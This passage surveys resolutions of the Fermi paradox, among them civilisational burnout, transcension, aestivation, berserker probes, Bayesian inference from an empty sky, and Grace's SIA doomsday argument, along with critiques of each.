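A civilisation can avoid burnout if it understands its situation in time and learns to put stability and well-being before growth. Wong and Bartlett call this a "homeostatic awakening". They cite as small precedents the ban on chemicals that destroy ozone, the 1982 moratorium on whaling, and the fall in the number of nuclear warheads worldwide from over 70,000 to under 14,000. Civilisations that burn out would be short-lived, while those that awaken could last a very long time, so L would have two typical values. Neither kind would spread through the galaxy. The easiest civilisations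 to detect would be those close to burnout, because they waste so much energy.

The model's forecast depends heavily on how much growth each innovation allows. With β = 1.2, as in the city data, burnout looks distant, because the population would have to grow 100,000-fold before the deadlines came ten times as often, if nothing else changed. Wong and Bartlett say that above β = 2 the intervals between deadlines add up to a finite total, so a civilisation would run out of time even if it met every deadline, while below 2 it could in theory continue for ever. That boundary is right if the population grows by the same amount between deadlines. If the population doubles each time, the total is finite for any β above 1, and with β = 1.2 it is only about 7.7 times the first interval.

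World population stopped growing hyperbolically because families chose to have fewer children. This happened without a collapse and mostly without a plan, so it also fits neither burnout nor a deliberate awakening. Wong and Bartlett allow that a civilisation might turn away from growth by accident. They describe their proposal as a hypothesis with no direct evidence yet, and accept that cities may be peculiar to life on Earth.

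Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object that a law about cities need not hold for a civilisation made of many cities. They compare this with research on diet, where breast cancer is more common in countries that eat more fat but not among individuals who do. The law also has exceptions among cities. Crime in Indian cities, for example, rises more slowly than population, with a β of about 0.87.

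Jackson and Criado-Perez also dispute the historical examples. Wong and Bartlett cite Babylon, Angkor and Chichén Itzá as cities that failed, but neighbouring or later societies took over much of what each had built and learned. Societies at different stages can learn from one another's crises, and governments can act on research, including Wong and Bartlett's own warning. Jackson and Criado-Perez's argument needs only a small chance of continued growth, because Wong and Bartlett's explanation fails if a few civilisations keep growing. They don't claim that such growth is likely.

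Burnout may be temporary. Wong and Bartlett expect survivors or another species to build cities again, and each new attempt gives a planet another chance to produce a civilisation that expands.

### Turning inward or waiting for the cold

The futurist John Smart thinks advanced civilisations disappear because they succeed. *The transcension hypothesis* (2012) proposes that they move into what he calls "inner space", using ever smaller and denser structures to think faster with less energy, until they end up in something like a black hole. He compares civilisations to identical twins, who differ in many details but develop along the same general lines. The paper's subtitle said that advanced civilisations "invariably" leave our universe, but Smart (2021), in *The Goodness of the Universe*, says more cautiously that they "may be" fated to turn inward.

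Computers have become smaller and denser, as the hypothesis predicts. But twins develop alike because they share their genes, and the only comparable thing that separate civilisations share is physics. Physics may make density advantageous without preventing civilisations from also sending out probes.

Another proposal is that the aliens are asleep, waiting for the universe to cool. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. It relies on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which is lower in colder surroundings. Even machines that avoid most erasures must erase some bits to correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will cool to its final temperature,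 some 10³⁰ times lower. A given amount of energy would then be enough for up to 10³⁰ times as many erasures. The energy in the Earth's mass alone would allow more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today.

On this hypothesis, an early civilisation expands, secures its territory and then waits. It could let most stars burn, because they lose only about 0.07 per cent of their mass as light. It would have more reason to stop the heaviest stars from forming, because they collapse into black holes and lock up matter. Galaxies under its control would therefore have fewer bright blue stars. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that a single civilisation that behaved differently would undermine the explanation. They suggest that a very old civilisation might enforce quiet throughout its territory. In that case, we may live inside that territory, and the civilisation would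 one day have to limit our technology or take us in.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a mistake in the physics of the original argument. Erasing a bit moves its disorder somewhere else, and the argument assumes that the disorder must go into the background radiation, whose temperature determines how much energy the erasure takes. But the universe is full of objects that are not yet in equilibrium with one another, and these can also absorb disorder.

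A civilisation can run an engine on the heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one and use the engine to erase bits, pushing the disorder into the cold body until the two temperatures are equal. The number of bits it can erase this way depends on how far the two bodies were from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of space or when it erases them.

Waiting would help only after a civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every such difference. Bennett and colleagues conclude that until then it has every reason to take over as much matter as it can before natural processes waste it. Stars waste matter constantly, so a civilisation that wanted to save resources would probably interfere with them in ways that astronomers could see. Bennett and colleagues warn that their model, like the original argument, leaves out some effects of the expansion of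 space. But if they are right, the wish to save resources is a reason to expect visible aliens.

In Fred Saberhagen's science fiction, berserkers are self-replicating machines that hunt down living things. Similar probes could keep the galaxy silent by destroying each new civilisation. But Earth has had life for billions of years, even though it would have been easier for such probes to sterilise the planet early. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion supposes that the machines have watched us throughout and made their plans before humans discovered fire. What we see is consistent with that, but it is also consistent with there being no machines.

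### What an empty sky can tell us

All these proposals imply a value for one number. Let q be the chance that a civilisation that reaches a singularity goes on to expand visibly. Suppose N civilisations reached one early enough and close enough for us to see the result. (This N includes civilisations that have since disappeared, unlike the N in the Drake equation.) If their fates are independent, the chance of seeing nothing is

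(1 − q)^N

| Earlier civilisations (N) | q = 0.001 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00003 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | practically zero | practically zero |

If we knew that 100 civilisations had come before us, silence would practically rule out a q of 0.1 but would be unsurprising if q were 0.01. With the 50 million implied by Garrett's figures, silence would have a 50% chance only if q were as low as about 1 in 70 million. If we are the first, we can infer nothing about q from silence.

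We don't know N, which makes the evidence about q much weaker. Suppose someone thinks q is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.1, and N equally likely to be 0 or 100. After finding the sky empty, they should lower the probability that q is 0.1 from 50 to 42 per cent. The probability that nobody came before us changes much more, rising from 50 to 85 per cent. The empty sky is therefore mainly evidence about the past, as Sandberg and colleagues found when they applied this evidence to the Drake equation.

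This limit applies generally. If a forecaster gives a 40 per cent chance that N is zero, the chance of silence is at least 40 per cent whatever q is, so silence can change the odds between any two values of q by a factor of at most 2.5. To draw a much stronger conclusion, the forecaster would need to be confident that other civilisations existed. Finding both that life began independently on Mars and that the later steps were easy could provide that confidence.

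Even an exact value of q would not tell us whether the civilisations that never expanded had died out or prospered at home.

The fates of different civilisations may also be linked. If there is a 10 per cent chance that travel between stars is impossible for everyone, there is at least a 10 per cent chance that we would see no expansion, even if a million civilisations came before us. The formula also assumes that people would be here to see an expansion. If any expansion through our region would have prevented humans from evolving, human observers would never see one, whatever the value of q. Philosophers disagree about how to allow for this.

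### Grace's argument from our own existence

Grace (2010) argues in *SIA doomsday* that our existence is evidence that the filter lies ahead. Her argument uses the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which people should consider a possible world more likely the more observers in their position it contains. Robin Hanson explains the argument in *Very Bad News* with three possible worlds of three planets each. In each world a filter stops two of the planets, at a stage that differs from world to world.

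| Where the filter lies | Civilisations at our stage | Probability at first | Probability under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before life | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Before intelligence | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Before the settlement of space | 3 | 1/3 | 3/5 |

A late filter lets more civilisations reach our stage, so SIA gives it more weight. If each world had a million planets instead of three, the probability that the filter lies ahead would rise to 99.9998 per cent. Hanson wrote that he now had to drastically increase his estimate of existential risk and had become far more eager to improve humanity's refuges.

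SIA also removes the main reason for thinking that the silence of the sky is weak evidence for a late filter. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* notes that silence cannot strongly favour a late filter while an extremely severe early one remains plausible. Under SIA, our existence counts overwhelmingly against such early filters, because they leave so few observers.

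Many philosophers reject SIA because it favours crowded worlds. Bostrom gives the example of physicists who must choose between two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Before anyone had done an experiment, a believer in SIA would be almost certain that the theory with more observers was true. Someone who rejects SIA can say that each of Hanson's three worlds contains at least one civilisation like ours, so our existence doesn't favour any of them. The chance that the filter lies ahead then stays at one in three.

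Hanson had adopted SIA to escape the older doomsday argument, however, and anyone who rejects SIA loses that escape. In that argument, people think of themselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If a population grows until it suddenly ends, most of its members live shortly before the end, so a random member should expect the end soon. In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) compared three principles for this kind of reasoning. Two of them, including SIA, reliably implied that people have underestimated the risk of extinction. The results of the third, the self-sampling assumption behind the doomsday argument, varied with the details. A sceptic can still reject all three and refuse to treat their own existence as a draw of any kind.

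Others accept SIA but deny that it leads to doom. *SIA won't doom you* objects that Grace's argument leaves out time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and a civilisation that appeared very early would see an empty sky because others had not yet had time to expand. Grace's conclusion therefore depends on whether we are early, which proponents and critics of the hard-steps model dispute.

The simulation objection is that an advanced civilisation might run computer simulations containing enormous numbers of people who believe they live at our stage of history. SIA would then favour worlds where civilisations survive long enough to run them, and would make each of us nearly certain of being in a simulation. The empty sky we see would be simulated too, so we could learn little from it about the universe outside.

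Even if Grace is right that the filter lies ahead, it doesn't have to be extinction. A hostile AI is also not the most likely cause. If such an AI would usually expand through space, we would expect to see signs of others that had done so, and we don't. A filter ahead of us would therefore mainly raise our estimate of the risk from disasters that leave nothing behind to expand, such as a war that destroys both people and machines.
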